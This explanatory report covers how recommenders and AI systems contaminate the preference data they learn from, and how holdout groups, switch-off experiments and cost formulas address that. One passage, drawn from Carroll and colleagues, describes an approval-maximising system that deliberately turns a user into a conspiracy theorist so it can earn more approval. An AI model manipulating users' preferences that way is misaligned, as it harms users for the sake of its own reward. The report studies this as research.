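# Designs that keep preference signals uncontaminated by AI influence

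## How AI systems shape the choices they learn from

A recommender system is software that picks the few films, songs, products or posts a person will see from a large catalogue. Companies that run these systems usually estimate what people want from records of what they do, such as plays, clicks, purchases, skips and the occasional thumbs-up, and rarely ask them directly. Similarly, developers of AI assistants such as chatbots have people rate or compare answers, fit a model that predicts those ratings, and then train the assistant to score well with that model. A *preference signal* is any recorded choice, rating or answer from which a system infers what a person wants.

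The people who supply preference signals have usually been looking at the system's output. When someone plays a record because it was at the top of the screen, the system records the same thing as when someone searches for it. *Contamination* is the part of a preference signal caused by the system's own influence, and the *baseline* is the situation without that influence. The potential for contamination is large. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports that recommendations drive about 80% of viewing on Netflix, which totaled some 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026.

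### The feedback loop

Many recommenders represent each person and each item as a list of numbers fitted to past behaviour. To predict how much a person will like an item, the software multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It then ranks the catalogue by predicted score and shows the top of the ranking. People choose from what they see, the software adds their choices to its log and refits the numbers, and the cycle repeats. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) defines this feedback loop as one in which people's choices determine the training data and the system's outputs influence their later choices.

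A very small intervention can change the feedback loop between a recommender system and its users. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Between 1 and 5 a.m. for about a week in spring 2022, the platform boosted the ranking of short clips in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. Each user in the treatment group received at most one boosted clip, in a feed of roughly 400 videos a day. During the campaign, that group spent 14.75% more time on the app at night than the randomly chosen control group, and in the eighth week after the boost ended the gap was still 3.6%.

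Luo and colleagues think the system had been showing some people too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it. Reactions to the clips supplied the missing data, and the recommendations changed. The share of gaming videos rose by almost 4%, and the share of videos about books fell by more than 2%. People also played a larger fraction of the videos recommended to them in nearly every category. This would happen if the system matched videos to people's tastes better, but also if the tastes themselves changed.

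### One listener, four kinds of influence

Suppose a listener likes jazz and folk equally and plays half of whatever a system offers. The system fills 900 slots with jazz and 100 with folk, so the log records 450 jazz plays and 50 folk plays. Someone who only counts plays will conclude that the listener prefers jazz nine to one. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because people can respond only to what the system shows them. The listener has not changed, and dividing plays by slots corrects the estimate, giving one half for both jazz (450/900) and folk (50/100).

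The feedback loop does not make this correction on its own. If the system allocates the next 1,000 slots in proportion to past plays, jazz gets 900 again, and every later round produces the same log. If the system favours the leader more strongly than that, folk's share shrinks, and dividing plays by offers also becomes unreliable. The standard error on folk's play rate is 5 percentage points with 100 offers and about 16 with ten, and the rate can't be computed at all if folk is never offered.

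Collecting more data of the same kind does not always help. Schmit and Riquelme (2018), in *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems*, proved this for a simple model in which people combine a platform's score with private tastes that the platform cannot see. The top-ranked item attracts many people who like it only moderately, while lower-ranked items attract only people who like them a lot, so the top item's average rating is too low relative to the others. When the best items are close enough in quality, scores based on these averages keep misleading a constant fraction of users no matter how long the system runs. This bias works against the top-ranked item, the reverse of the jazz case, so there is no safe rule of thumb about which way to correct.

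Now the system puts a "picked for you" label on the jazz, and the listener plays 60% of it. The log records 540 jazz plays and 50 folk plays. Dividing by the number of offers gives 60% for jazz and 50% for folk, which looks like a mild taste for jazz, but the label caused the entire difference. This is an *advice effect*, a change in a choice caused by seeing the AI's suggestion at the moment of choosing.

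An experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial film-recommendation site, comes close to separating the effect of recommending a film from the effect of merely bringing it to mind. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) randomly split the 750 films that the site rated most suitable for each user into three groups. They left one group alone, asked users in surveys what they expected of films in the second, and both asked about and recommended films in the third. Over six months, more than 1,000 users watched 1.2% of the films left alone. The survey questions added 0.2 percentage points to that, and recommendation added 1.8. Recommendations worked partly by informing users, since those who had been unsure about a film moved their expectations towards the site's predicted rating. This may well leave viewers better off, but it makes their choices weaker evidence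 of what they would have picked unprompted.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) fitted a statistical model to the viewing of two million Netflix users. It compared the chance that a user would watch a title the system had chosen to recommend to them with the chance that an average user would watch it without the recommendation. Prior inclination accounted for 51.3% of the difference. The recommendation accounted for the rest, mostly because the system sends titles to people on whom a recommendation has an unusually large effect. If the model is right, roughly half of what looks like extra liking in that comparison is contamination.

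Months later, the label is gone, but the listener still plays 60% of the jazz. This is a *lasting change*, a change in what a person wants or does that persists after the AI's influence stops. The log again contains 540 and 50, the same counts the label produced, so no one can tell from the counts alone whether a listener is following advice or has changed taste.

Some of the better evidence of lasting change in real people comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). Gauthier and colleagues paid users of the social network X to spend about seven weeks in 2023 on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, assigned at random, and 4,965 people finished. Among those who had been on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions about policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction.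 Switching it off had no comparable effect on those who had been using it, and party allegiance did not change in either group. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this asymmetry partly to the algorithm leading people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. The two groups had chosen their own feeds before the study and may differ in other ways, so the comparison only suggests that turning a system off is a poor way to return people to their baseline.

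The listener's friends, who never used the system, also hear more jazz because the listener plays it to them. *Spillover* is influence that reaches a person through other people, suppliers or shared data, without any exposure of their own. *Exposure* means being shown an item, a recommendation or a piece of AI advice. A record label that signed more jazz musicians because jazz plays were up would spread the influence further. Spillover matters for measurement because the friends look like a clean comparison group. If their own taste for jazz has risen by four points, comparing the listener with them makes a ten-point change look like a six-point one.

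### Repeated training on contaminated choices

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) is an early demonstration, by simulation, of what the loop can do over many rounds. It adapts Schmit and Riquelme's user model to simulate communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. Every item has a true utility between 0 and 1 for each user, who knows most of that utility in advance. At each step, ten new items arrive and each user consumes one item they have not had before. They choose the item with the highest score, which is its known utility multiplied by its rank in the recommended list to the power −0.8. Tenth place therefore counts for about a sixth as much as first.

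Fixing the true utilities makes possible a comparison that no live platform can run, since the simulation can include an ideal recommender that ranks items by what each user would really get from them. Chaney and colleagues set five others against it:

- popularity ranking
- content filtering, which matches an item's attributes to a user's profile
- matrix factorization, a way of learning the multiplied lists of numbers from past choices
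- social filtering, which goes by what a user's contacts consumed
- random order

All the experiments used ten random seeds. In one set of runs, each algorithm trained once, after 50 steps, and then served recommendations for another 50. In the other set, it started after ten steps and retrained at each of the remaining 90 on all the data so far.

To measure homogenization, they paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had consumed by the number either had consumed. They then subtracted the same figure under ideal recommendations. After a single training, the overlap rose slightly, then drifted back to the ideal level. With repeated training, every algorithm except random order raised the overlap above the ideal level, and it rose further with each cycle without a matching gain in utility. Users who benefited least from the system tended to have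 converged most on their nearest neighbour, which may mean that homogenization harms people with minority tastes.

The simulated users knew on average 98% of an item's utility before choosing it, so they could learn almost nothing from recommendations, which makes the failure to raise utility less surprising. The MovieLens viewers clearly knew less. The simulation also held tastes fixed, which rules out lasting change. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) instead presents a mathematical model in which tastes drift towards whatever the system recommends, while the algorithm treats them as constant. Algorithms that stick more closely to their current best guess can polarize tastes. Under some conditions the algorithm still learns people's preferences correctly, even though it may have helped form them, so accurate prediction doesn't prove that the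 signal is uncontaminated.

Newer work with real data only partly supports the homogenization result. Barlacchi and colleagues seeded their simulations with the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm, then retrained eight algorithms monthly over two simulated years. On the Amazon data, three of the algorithms produced more than twice as much overlap between users when users always followed recommendations as when they never did. On Last.fm, the largest increase was about 15%, and one algorithm slightly reduced the overlap. The variety of each person's consumption shrank over time under all eight algorithms. This happened at every rate of following recommendations, including zero, so some of the narrowing must come from how the simulation models users' own choices.

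Better recommendation algorithms need not push everyone towards the same titles. For 60 days in early 2025, Aridor and colleagues compared a frozen version of the Netflix recommender with one that kept receiving updates, across 8.5 million subscribers. The updated version spread viewing away from the biggest hits, lowering a standard index of concentration by 1.2%, and increased viewing hours by 0.37%. It also raised the share of viewing sessions that opened with a recommended title by 0.5%, so the system influenced more of the viewing log even as the log became more varied. Because both groups had a recommender, the experiment does not show what either would have watched without one.

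### Three things "uncontaminated" can mean

Anyone cleaning a preference signal has to decide what the clean version would record. It could record what a person wants now, corrected for what the system showed them. It could also record what they would choose now without advice, or what they would want if the system had never influenced them. For the jazz and folk listener, these three differ as follows, where each percentage is the share of offers played.

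| Moment | Plays in the log (jazz / folk) | Corrected for what was shown | Without advice | Had the system never influenced them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the label | 450 / 50 | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| With the label | 540 / 50 | 60% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| Months later, label gone | 540 / 50 | 60% / 50% | 60% / 50% | 50% / 50% |

Different designs for protecting preference signals target different columns. Showing some items at random, with known probabilities, helps correct for what was shown. Asking people for a judgement before they see any AI output is meant to capture what they would choose without advice. Keeping randomly chosen people off the system from the start is meant to address the last column. Modelling the influence to subtract it can target any of the three, depending on the baseline the modeller assumes.

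*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest example of why someone would want the last column. Bob does not want to see conspiracy videos, but if a system shows them to him anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who does. The first video scores −100 by his original standards, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones. A system that maximizes his total approval, judged by his standards at each step, will therefore convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Even after correcting the converted Bob's log for everything the system showed him and removing all advice, the log will still accurately record that he wants conspiracy videos.

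Training on a user's earlier preferences is not a general solution. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot trained on a user's initial preferences. If the user starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may go on encouraging them when he would otherwise have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues also note that Bob's case could be retold so that the influence looks welcome, without changing the mathematics. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes permissible preference change from outright manipulation, but a log of choices doesn't show which is which. The chatbot case is a thought experiment, whereas all the measurements above come from recommenders and feeds.

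Some philosophers, including John Dewey, doubt that people have settled wants before they act. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews this tradition. The doubt is most serious for the last column, which requires there to be a fact about what someone would have wanted if they had lived a different life.

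## Holdout groups that never receive recommendations

A *holdout group* is a randomly chosen set of people whom a company keeps off a system to compare their behaviour with that of its users. Someone who has never had a recommender cannot have followed its advice or picked up new tastes from using it, so a holdout is the most direct way to observe behaviour without the recommender's influence. In practice, companies withhold only one part of a product, such as feed ranking or ads, so the rest of the product can still influence the group's behaviour.

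### Building a holdout

Twitter, now X, ran the best-documented holdout group. When it introduced a ranked home timeline in 2016, it kept 1% of its users worldwide on the old one. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, most of whom worked for the company, describe the set-up in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021).

Twitter randomly assigned existing accounts when the experiment began and new accounts at sign-up. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in tastes that nobody has recorded. Assigning accounts this early also rules out habits carried over from a ranked timeline, because the holdout accounts have never had one.

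People in a holdout still need a feed, so Twitter showed them tweets and retweets from the accounts they followed, newest first, with a simple rule for removing duplicates. Another 4% of accounts, the treatment group, had the same ranked timeline as users outside the experiment. That timeline included some tweets from accounts the user did not follow, and its ranking relied partly on models trained on past behaviour to estimate how likely the user was to like, retweet or reply to each tweet.

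Each assignment lasted for the life of the account, so the holdout's feed kept working much as it had before 2016 even as engineers changed the ranking over the years. Many firms also use the word "holdout" for a weaker design, which keeps people off only a single change to a recommender. The Netflix comparison between a frozen and an updated recommender had this form, and *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, a directory of leaked Facebook documents compiled by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists a document about a "2018 Relevance Ranking Holdout". Such a group can show what the change did, but its members' choices can't serve as a baseline because they have had a recommender all along.

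The comparison has to keep people in the groups they were originally assigned to, whatever they do afterwards. Treated users of Twitter's phone apps could switch to "latest Tweets first", and the app switched them back after a period of inactivity. Huszár and colleagues still counted these people as treated. Moving them to the other group or dropping them would have made the two groups differ in how inclined people were to change settings, and the benefit of random assignment would have been lost. Because the treated group includes people who switched ranking off, the comparison somewhat understates the effect of ranking on those who actually use it.

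Twitter also kept the holdout's data out of the training of its ranking models, but it routinely tested the models' predictions on holdout users and drew on the results when deciding which features to launch. So models trained on contaminated behaviour were tested on people whose timelines no model had ranked. This is a sensible use of a small clean group, but it complicates research because Twitter used differences between the groups to improve the ranking, which made the treatment partly dependent on the experiment.

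### Twitter's amplification ratio

Huszár and colleagues used the holdout to measure how far the ranking spread politicians' tweets. For any set of tweets on a given day, they counted the users in each group who saw at least one of them. Seeing a tweet meant that at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. If T treated users and C holdout users saw something from the set, the amplification ratio is

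a = ((T + 1) / (4C + 4) − 1) × 100%

The factor of four adjusts for the treatment group being four times as large as the holdout. The added constants keep the ratio defined on days when nobody in the holdout saw any tweets from the set. A ratio of 0% means a treated user was as likely as a holdout user to see one of the tweets, and 100% means twice as likely.

In Canada, the ratio was 43% for Liberal members of parliament and 167% for Conservatives, averaged over the spring and summer of 2020. For every 1,000 holdout users who saw a Conservative's tweet, about 10,700 treated users did. If both groups had been equally likely to see it, the number would have been 4,000. For a Liberal's tweet, it was about 5,700. In six of the seven countries studied, the ranking amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than that of the left. In Germany, there was no significant difference.

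This result applies to parties as groups, not necessarily to individual politicians. When Huszár and colleagues compared politicians one by one, they found no significant link between party and amplification. The two findings can both be true because a party's reach counts each user once, however many of its politicians that user sees, so it depends on how much the politicians' audiences overlap. The general tilt seems to have outlasted the company's change of ownership. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues found greater exposure for right-leaning accounts in feeds collected after the change.

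The amplification ratio measures what people saw rather than what they wanted. To get a preference signal from the same holdout, researchers would have to compare what the two groups liked, replied to and chose to follow. That signal would still be partly contaminated, because Twitter withheld personalization only from the home timeline. Holdout users still received recommendations in the Explore tab, in search, by email and in push notifications, as well as "Who to follow" suggestions. Those suggestions affected even the chronological timeline, because it consists of posts from the accounts a person follows, and a recommender had helped choose those accounts. Holdout users also read tweets by people who used the ranked timeline, so some of its influence reached them indirectly.

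### Facebook's group without ads

Since 2013, Facebook has shown almost no ads to a random 0.5% of its users. This group is often cited alongside Twitter's, but its members still see a feed that Facebook ranks for them, so the ranking influences their clicks and likes as much as anyone else's.

It is still instructive, partly because the company assigned people when they signed up, so those in the holdout group have never had the usual ads. They may still see a few video ads, or display ads on the web version. According to slides on this research by Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, users do not know which group they are in.

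Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, asked whether nine years of ads had made Facebook less valuable to users. In 2022 they offered 53,083 users in 13 countries a randomly chosen sum, between $5 and $100 in the US, to stop using Facebook for a month. Participants knew that the researchers might pick them and carry out their choice, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. In their 2024 working paper, which had a slightly larger sample of 53,166, the median price of giving up Facebook was $31.95 in the group without ads and $31.04 in the group with them. The difference is not statistically significant, and the study had a good chance of detecting one of $3.18 or more.

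Yet the group with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. Treated as a preference signal, time spent would imply that ads made people like Facebook noticeably less, but the money offers do not support that conclusion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that ads may simply send people to other sites. Even when a holdout removes an influence from a signal, the signal can still be a poor measure of what people want.

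Some users leave during a long holdout, which can bias the comparison. If ads drove away the users who minded them most, those who remained would be unusually tolerant and the ads would look harmless. According to the slides, the two groups had similar lengths of membership, which is some reassurance. Short experiments can also make ads look more harmless than they are, because people may take a while to change their habits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment by Huang and colleagues on the music service Pandora, in which listeners were three times as sensitive to the number of ads as a month-long test would have suggested.

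Four of the seven researchers on the Facebook study were Meta employees, and a fifth was a former employee. Outsiders seldom learn about holdout groups except through studies like this one, and it is hard to tell which groups still exist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues described Facebook's group as ongoing in August 2024. The detailed public account of Twitter's group dates from 2021, before the company changed hands. Neither company appears to have said publicly whether its holdout is still running in 2026.

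### Never exposed and switched off

It is much easier to switch a recommender off for some of its current users than to keep people off it for years. The two designs answer different questions, however. Suppose a company divides listeners at random into three groups, all of whom start out playing half of the jazz they are offered. After a year:

- Listeners who never had the recommender still play 50% of the jazz.
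- Listeners who have the recommender play 60%.
- Listeners who had it until last month, when the company switched it off, play 57%.

Comparing listeners who still have the recommender with those whose recommender the company switched off would show an effect of only 3 percentage points. The full effect is 10 points. The other 7 are lasting change, which appears only when the switched-off group is compared with listeners who never had the recommender. If the change in taste were complete, switching the recommender off would have no effect, so the first comparison would make it look harmless even though its influence was at its deepest.

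In February 2018, a Facebook researcher all but shut off feed ranking for 0.05% of users, according to a leaked internal document that Kantrowitz (2021) reported on in *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment*. The excerpts in Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* say that these users hid 50% more posts and interacted less with what they saw. They scrolled for longer in search of something interesting, and Facebook earned more because they scrolled past more ads. They also saw twice as many posts from public pages they did not follow, often because a friend had commented there. An internal report from 2014 likewise found that people posted less and logged in less often when they could turn ranking off, according to ETCentric's *Automated News Feed May Be Good for Facebook and Users* (2021), which cites coverage in The Washington Post.

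Facebook concluded that users were better off with ranking, and this may well be right for the people in the test. But Facebook had been ranking feeds since 2009, and those people had built their friend lists while an algorithm filtered what they saw. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* describes a leaked presentation from May 2018 in which an employee made this point. When ranking is good, befriending someone you have little in common with has almost no downside, because you will rarely see their posts. When ranking is removed, all those posts appear at once. Other employees disagreed with the presentation, and no one seems to have tested the idea directly. If it is correct, some of the extra hiding in 2018 was a reaction to friend lists that ranking had helped to fill, and people who had never had a ranked feed would have hidden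 less.

People cannot reject a post they never see, so a ranking that buries unwanted posts also removes most of the chances to reject them. The unranked feed showed people these posts again, and they hid more posts as a result, which put those rejections back into the log.

The seven-week experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, published in *Nature*, is the best available comparison of turning a feed algorithm on with turning it off. Turning it on shifted opinions by 0.12 standard deviations, while turning it off changed the same index by about 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. The switch-off comparison had 3,759 participants and the switch-on comparison only 1,206, so a small sample does not explain the missing effect.

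New follows may explain part of this asymmetry. At the end, 11.7% of those who had switched the algorithm on followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Users choose whom to follow, and those follows remain when the algorithm is turned off. A browser extension recorded what some participants would have seen in each feed. After seven weeks with the algorithm, people's *chronological* feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. That estimate comes from a small sample and has a wide margin of error, but it illustrates how an unranked feed can keep showing posts from accounts that a ranking algorithm once promoted.

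The other possible explanation for the asymmetry is that participants had chosen their own starting feeds, with 76% choosing the algorithmic one. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each starting group to match the other in age, education and similar characteristics, and the asymmetry remained, but they could not rule out differences in unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. The chronological users were also not a true never-exposed group, because the algorithmic feed is X's default and many of them had probably used it at some point. If the algorithm's influence is strongest early on, the 0.12 would underestimate its effect on a newcomer.

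In an earlier and larger collaboration with Meta, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months during the 2020 US election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). These users spent substantially less time on both platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content, but their polarization, political knowledge and other main attitudes did not change significantly. This is evidence that removing a feed algorithm for three months has little political influence on people who have used it for years, as was also the case on X. It is weaker evidence that feed algorithms have little political influence in general, though many readers took it that way.

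Gauthier and colleagues cite more evidence for this reading. When researchers paid people to leave Facebook in 2018, political polarization fell. Unlike switching to a chronological feed, leaving cuts people off from the accounts they follow. The comparison is loose, because people who leave also lose everything else on Facebook.

Researchers also dispute what Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta changed the algorithmic feed in the middle of the experiment. It made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to its ranking around the election, some of them meant to make untrustworthy news less visible. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in the period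 after election day. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Courthouse News reports that the study's independent observer, Michael Wagner, said Facebook had publicly announced changing its algorithm but the researchers had not widely discussed it.

If the emergency measures cut the algorithmic feed's share of untrustworthy content by 24% throughout the experiment, then without them that share would have been about 22% below the chronological feed's, instead of 41%. The true correction is probably smaller, because the measures overlapped with only part of the experiment and a surge in election misinformation may have inflated the 24%. The calculation is also rough because the two datasets define untrustworthy content differently.

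Random assignment does not protect against this kind of problem. Guess and colleagues measured a real difference for those weeks, because both groups experienced the same period, but it concerned an algorithm that Meta did not normally use. A baseline requires a record of what happened in both groups. A holdout that runs for years helps because a sudden change in the ranking should show up as a sudden change in the gap between the groups. A three-month experiment provides little data from before or after such a change for comparison.

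### People who opt out

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. Millions of people could now be using these versions, but they are a poor substitute for a holdout group, mainly because they chose those feeds themselves.

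The X experiment gives some idea of how much such people differ. Before it began, participants who used the chronological feed were on average a year and a half older than the others. More of them had a college education (63% against 56%), and more used X for hard news (73% against 68%). If educated news readers would have followed more newspapers under any feed, comparing them with everyone else would wrongly attribute that difference to the algorithm. Reweighting can correct for age and education because surveys record them, but not for the reason someone sought out the setting. A person who opts out because the recommendations annoyed them almost by definition has tastes that the recommender served badly.

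People who opt out have usually been exposed to recommendations too. They keep the follows, subscriptions and perhaps the tastes they acquired earlier, so they are closer to the listeners whose recommendations were switched off than to those who never had any. Some also return to the recommended feed, which Twitter's app encouraged by resetting their choice. A feed without profiling may still rank posts, for instance by putting the country's most popular ones at the top, which would influence everyone in the same direction rather than each person differently.

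An opt-out setting can still support a proper experiment if someone other than the users decides who opts out. Without help from X, Gauthier and colleagues paid participants to keep to a randomly assigned feed. In the sample whose settings they could observe, 89% complied. But they could not find people who had never seen the algorithmic feed, and only the company can create such a group on a platform where that feed is the default.

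### From a clean population to one person's wants

Even in a perfectly run holdout, users choose from what the feed's design shows them. A chronological feed favours whoever posts most often and most recently. On X in 2023, news organizations supplied about 27% of the posts in chronological feeds and 11% in algorithmic ones. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), an audit of Twitter's ranking, also reports that news outlets were far more dominant in the chronological timeline and that accounts can spam that timeline by posting constantly. A holdout user who reads a lot of news may be very interested in it, or may read it only because the feed shows so much of it.

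So holding people out removes the recommender's advice and its lasting effects on them, but the selection effect remains in a different form. If a music service shows its holdout every new record in order of release, and jazz labels release twice as many records as folk labels, a listener who likes both equally will play twice as much jazz. The remedy is again to divide plays by offers, which requires the company to log what holdout users saw as carefully as it does for everyone else.

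The other limit is that a holdout shows the recommender's effect on a group, but not on individual listeners. If treated listeners play 60% of the jazz and holdout listeners 50%, the recommender has raised the average by ten points. It might have moved everyone by ten points, or one listener in five by fifty and the others not at all. The averages can't distinguish these cases, which would call for very different responses. Comparing the full spread of tastes in the two groups narrows the possibilities, but it doesn't show which listeners changed. For example, a treated listener who plays 80% of the jazz may have come up from 40%, or may always have loved it.

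A company could try to estimate each treated user's uninfluenced preferences by training a model only on holdout users and using it to predict what the treated user would have chosen. This requires matching treated users to similar people in the holdout. A person's history on the platform is usually the best predictor of their taste, but a treated user's history is already contaminated. Age, country and activity from before the recommender was introduced are safe to use, but they are probably much weaker predictors. The prediction would then describe people who resemble the user in a few respects, and the company would still have no record of the user's own uninfluenced preferences.

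## How large a holdout must be and what it costs

Twitter's holdout contained 1% of its users, and Facebook's ad-free group contained 0.5%. A larger holdout gives a more reliable baseline but denies more people the system's benefits. The fullest theory of this trade-off comes from medicine. *Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2025) works out how many patients doctors should treat without a computed risk score so that statisticians can keep the score accurate for everyone else.

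### Risk scores that change their own data

A risk score estimates a patient's chance of falling ill. Doctors treat patients with high scores, and if the treatment works, fewer of them fall ill. A score retrained on those patients' records will then underestimate their risk without treatment.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues illustrate this with ASPRE, a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous high-blood-pressure condition of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. In their deliberately exaggerated example, 60% of women with certain test results develop the condition under ordinary care, but only 2% do if nearly all of them take aspirin. Once doctors prescribe aspirin based on the score, the records show a risk of 2%. A score retrained on those records would rate these women as low-risk, and doctors would stop giving them special attention. Their risk might then rise to 70%, which is worse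 than with no score.

Retraining on such records is called naive updating. The alternative is to retrain only on a holdout of patients whose doctors never saw a score. Patients who had a score but no treatment are not a substitute, because their doctors may have decided not to treat them because of the score.

### The cost formula

Suppose N people need care between one update of the score and the next, and n of them are in the holdout. The total cost is

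l(n) = k1 n + k2(n)(N − n)

- k1 is the average cost per person in the holdout, such as the chance of illness under ordinary care.
- k2(n) is the average cost per person whose doctor uses a score trained on n holdout members.
- N − n is the number of people whose doctors use the score.

The people in the holdout are worse off before the update and everyone else benefits after it, so the formula assumes that the two periods are the same size.

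Each person added to the holdout loses k1 − k2(n) by going without the score, but slightly improves the score for everyone else. The first few hundred people improve it a lot and later ones barely at all, so at some point the loss exceeds the gain. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that a best size exists under four conditions: the cost per held-out person must not depend on how many others are held out, more data must always help, each addition must help less than the one before, and a well-trained score must do better than ordinary care while a badly trained one does worse.

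A simple choice for the cost per user is k2(n) = a + b/n. Here a is the cost that would remain even with unlimited data, and b measures how much data the score needs. Substituting this into the formula gives

l(n) = (k1 − a)n + bN/n + aN − b

The first term grows with the holdout, the second shrinks, and the rest does not depend on n. The total is lowest where the first two terms are equal, at

n* = √(bN / (k1 − a))

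With the illustrative values k1 = 1, a = 0.2, b = 80 and N = 1,000,000, the best holdout is 10,000 people, or 1%.

| Holdout size | Share of population | Cost per user | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.280 | 280,720 |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 0.216 | 219,920 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.208 | 215,920 |
| 20,000 | 2% | 0.204 | 219,920 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.201 | 280,720 |

A holdout half or double the best size raises the total by less than 2%, so a rough estimate is good enough. A holdout that is 5,000 people too small adds 4,000 to the total, while one that is 5,000 too large adds only about 1,300, so Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring on the large side.

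For a platform with 100,000,000 users, the best holdout is 100,000 people, or 0.1%. For one with 10,000 users, it is 1,000 people, or 10%. A large platform therefore needs to hold out a much smaller share of its users than a small one to get a clean baseline.

### How costs grow with the population

The main theorems concern excess cost, meaning the cost above what a perfect score would achieve. With a holdout, excess cost can grow as slowly as N to the power 2/3, where N is the population size. If statisticians never update the score, or update it naively, excess cost grows at least in proportion to N. When the population grows a thousandfold, excess cost can therefore grow as little as about a hundredfold with a holdout, but it grows at least about a thousandfold in the other two cases.

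The slower growth depends on updating the score more often as the population grows. On a fixed schedule, the score goes out of date between updates, which adds some cost for every user, so excess cost is again proportional to N. Even then, for large populations, the holdout does about as well as an imaginary procedure that could observe untreated risk without holding anyone out.

Naive updating does badly because a good score makes the next one poor. Doctors use the good score to prevent many illnesses, so the records used to build the next score no longer reflect untreated risk. A poor score may leave more accurate records, but it harms patients while doctors are using it. Over two consecutive periods, patients therefore suffer some harm that more data cannot prevent.

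These results assume that untreated risk changes gradually and unpredictably, that the score's squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and that the harm is proportional to that error. If risk does not change, keeping the old score is better than holding anyone out. If the model is too simple to capture the true risk, excess cost grows in proportion to N even with a holdout. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also assume that nobody can record exactly which treatments happened because of the score. Where such records exist, other methods may have a lower cost.

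### The pre-eclampsia estimate

For ASPRE, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues imagined a population of 5 million with 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, which makes N about 400,000. They assumed that doctors would give aspirin to the 10% of women with the highest estimated risk. One estimation method gave a best holdout size of 12,684 pregnancies (90% confidence interval 10,811 to 14,556), and a more flexible method gave 13,313. They recommend holding out about 12,000 pregnancies, or 3% of the total, late in the five-year period so that the data are recent.

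The estimated risk of pre-eclampsia is 2.354% in the holdout and 2.034% for women whose doctors use the updated score. With 12,684 women held out, that difference comes to about 41 extra cases. The other 387,000 or so women would have about 1,240 fewer cases than if nobody had a score, but that reduction is the benefit of having a score at all, not of using a holdout rather than some other way of updating it.

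The exact size is only a rough estimate, because Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues did not have the original patient data and estimated the learning curve from synthetic data. They arrived at 10,271 in a 2023 preprint, but the expected number of cases was almost the same, at 8,172 compared with 8,177 in the final version. The cost curve is evidently very flat here too.

### Use in practice and related work

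Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues have released their method as a software package, *OptHoldoutSize*, but there seems to be no published case of a health service using a holdout to retrain a risk score. The nearest real example is SPARRA, which predicts emergency hospital admissions in Scotland. Family doctors have had access to its third version since 2012, so their responses to it may have contaminated the data for the fourth. Liley, Bohner and colleagues had no holdout in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (2024), although three of them also developed the holdout theory. They suggested giving doctors the higher of the old and new scores.

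This avoids telling doctors that a high-risk patient is safe, but it makes predictions slightly less accurate. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider it satisfactory for one update but untenable in the long run, because it tends to overestimate risk. They recommend planning for updates before anyone starts using a score.

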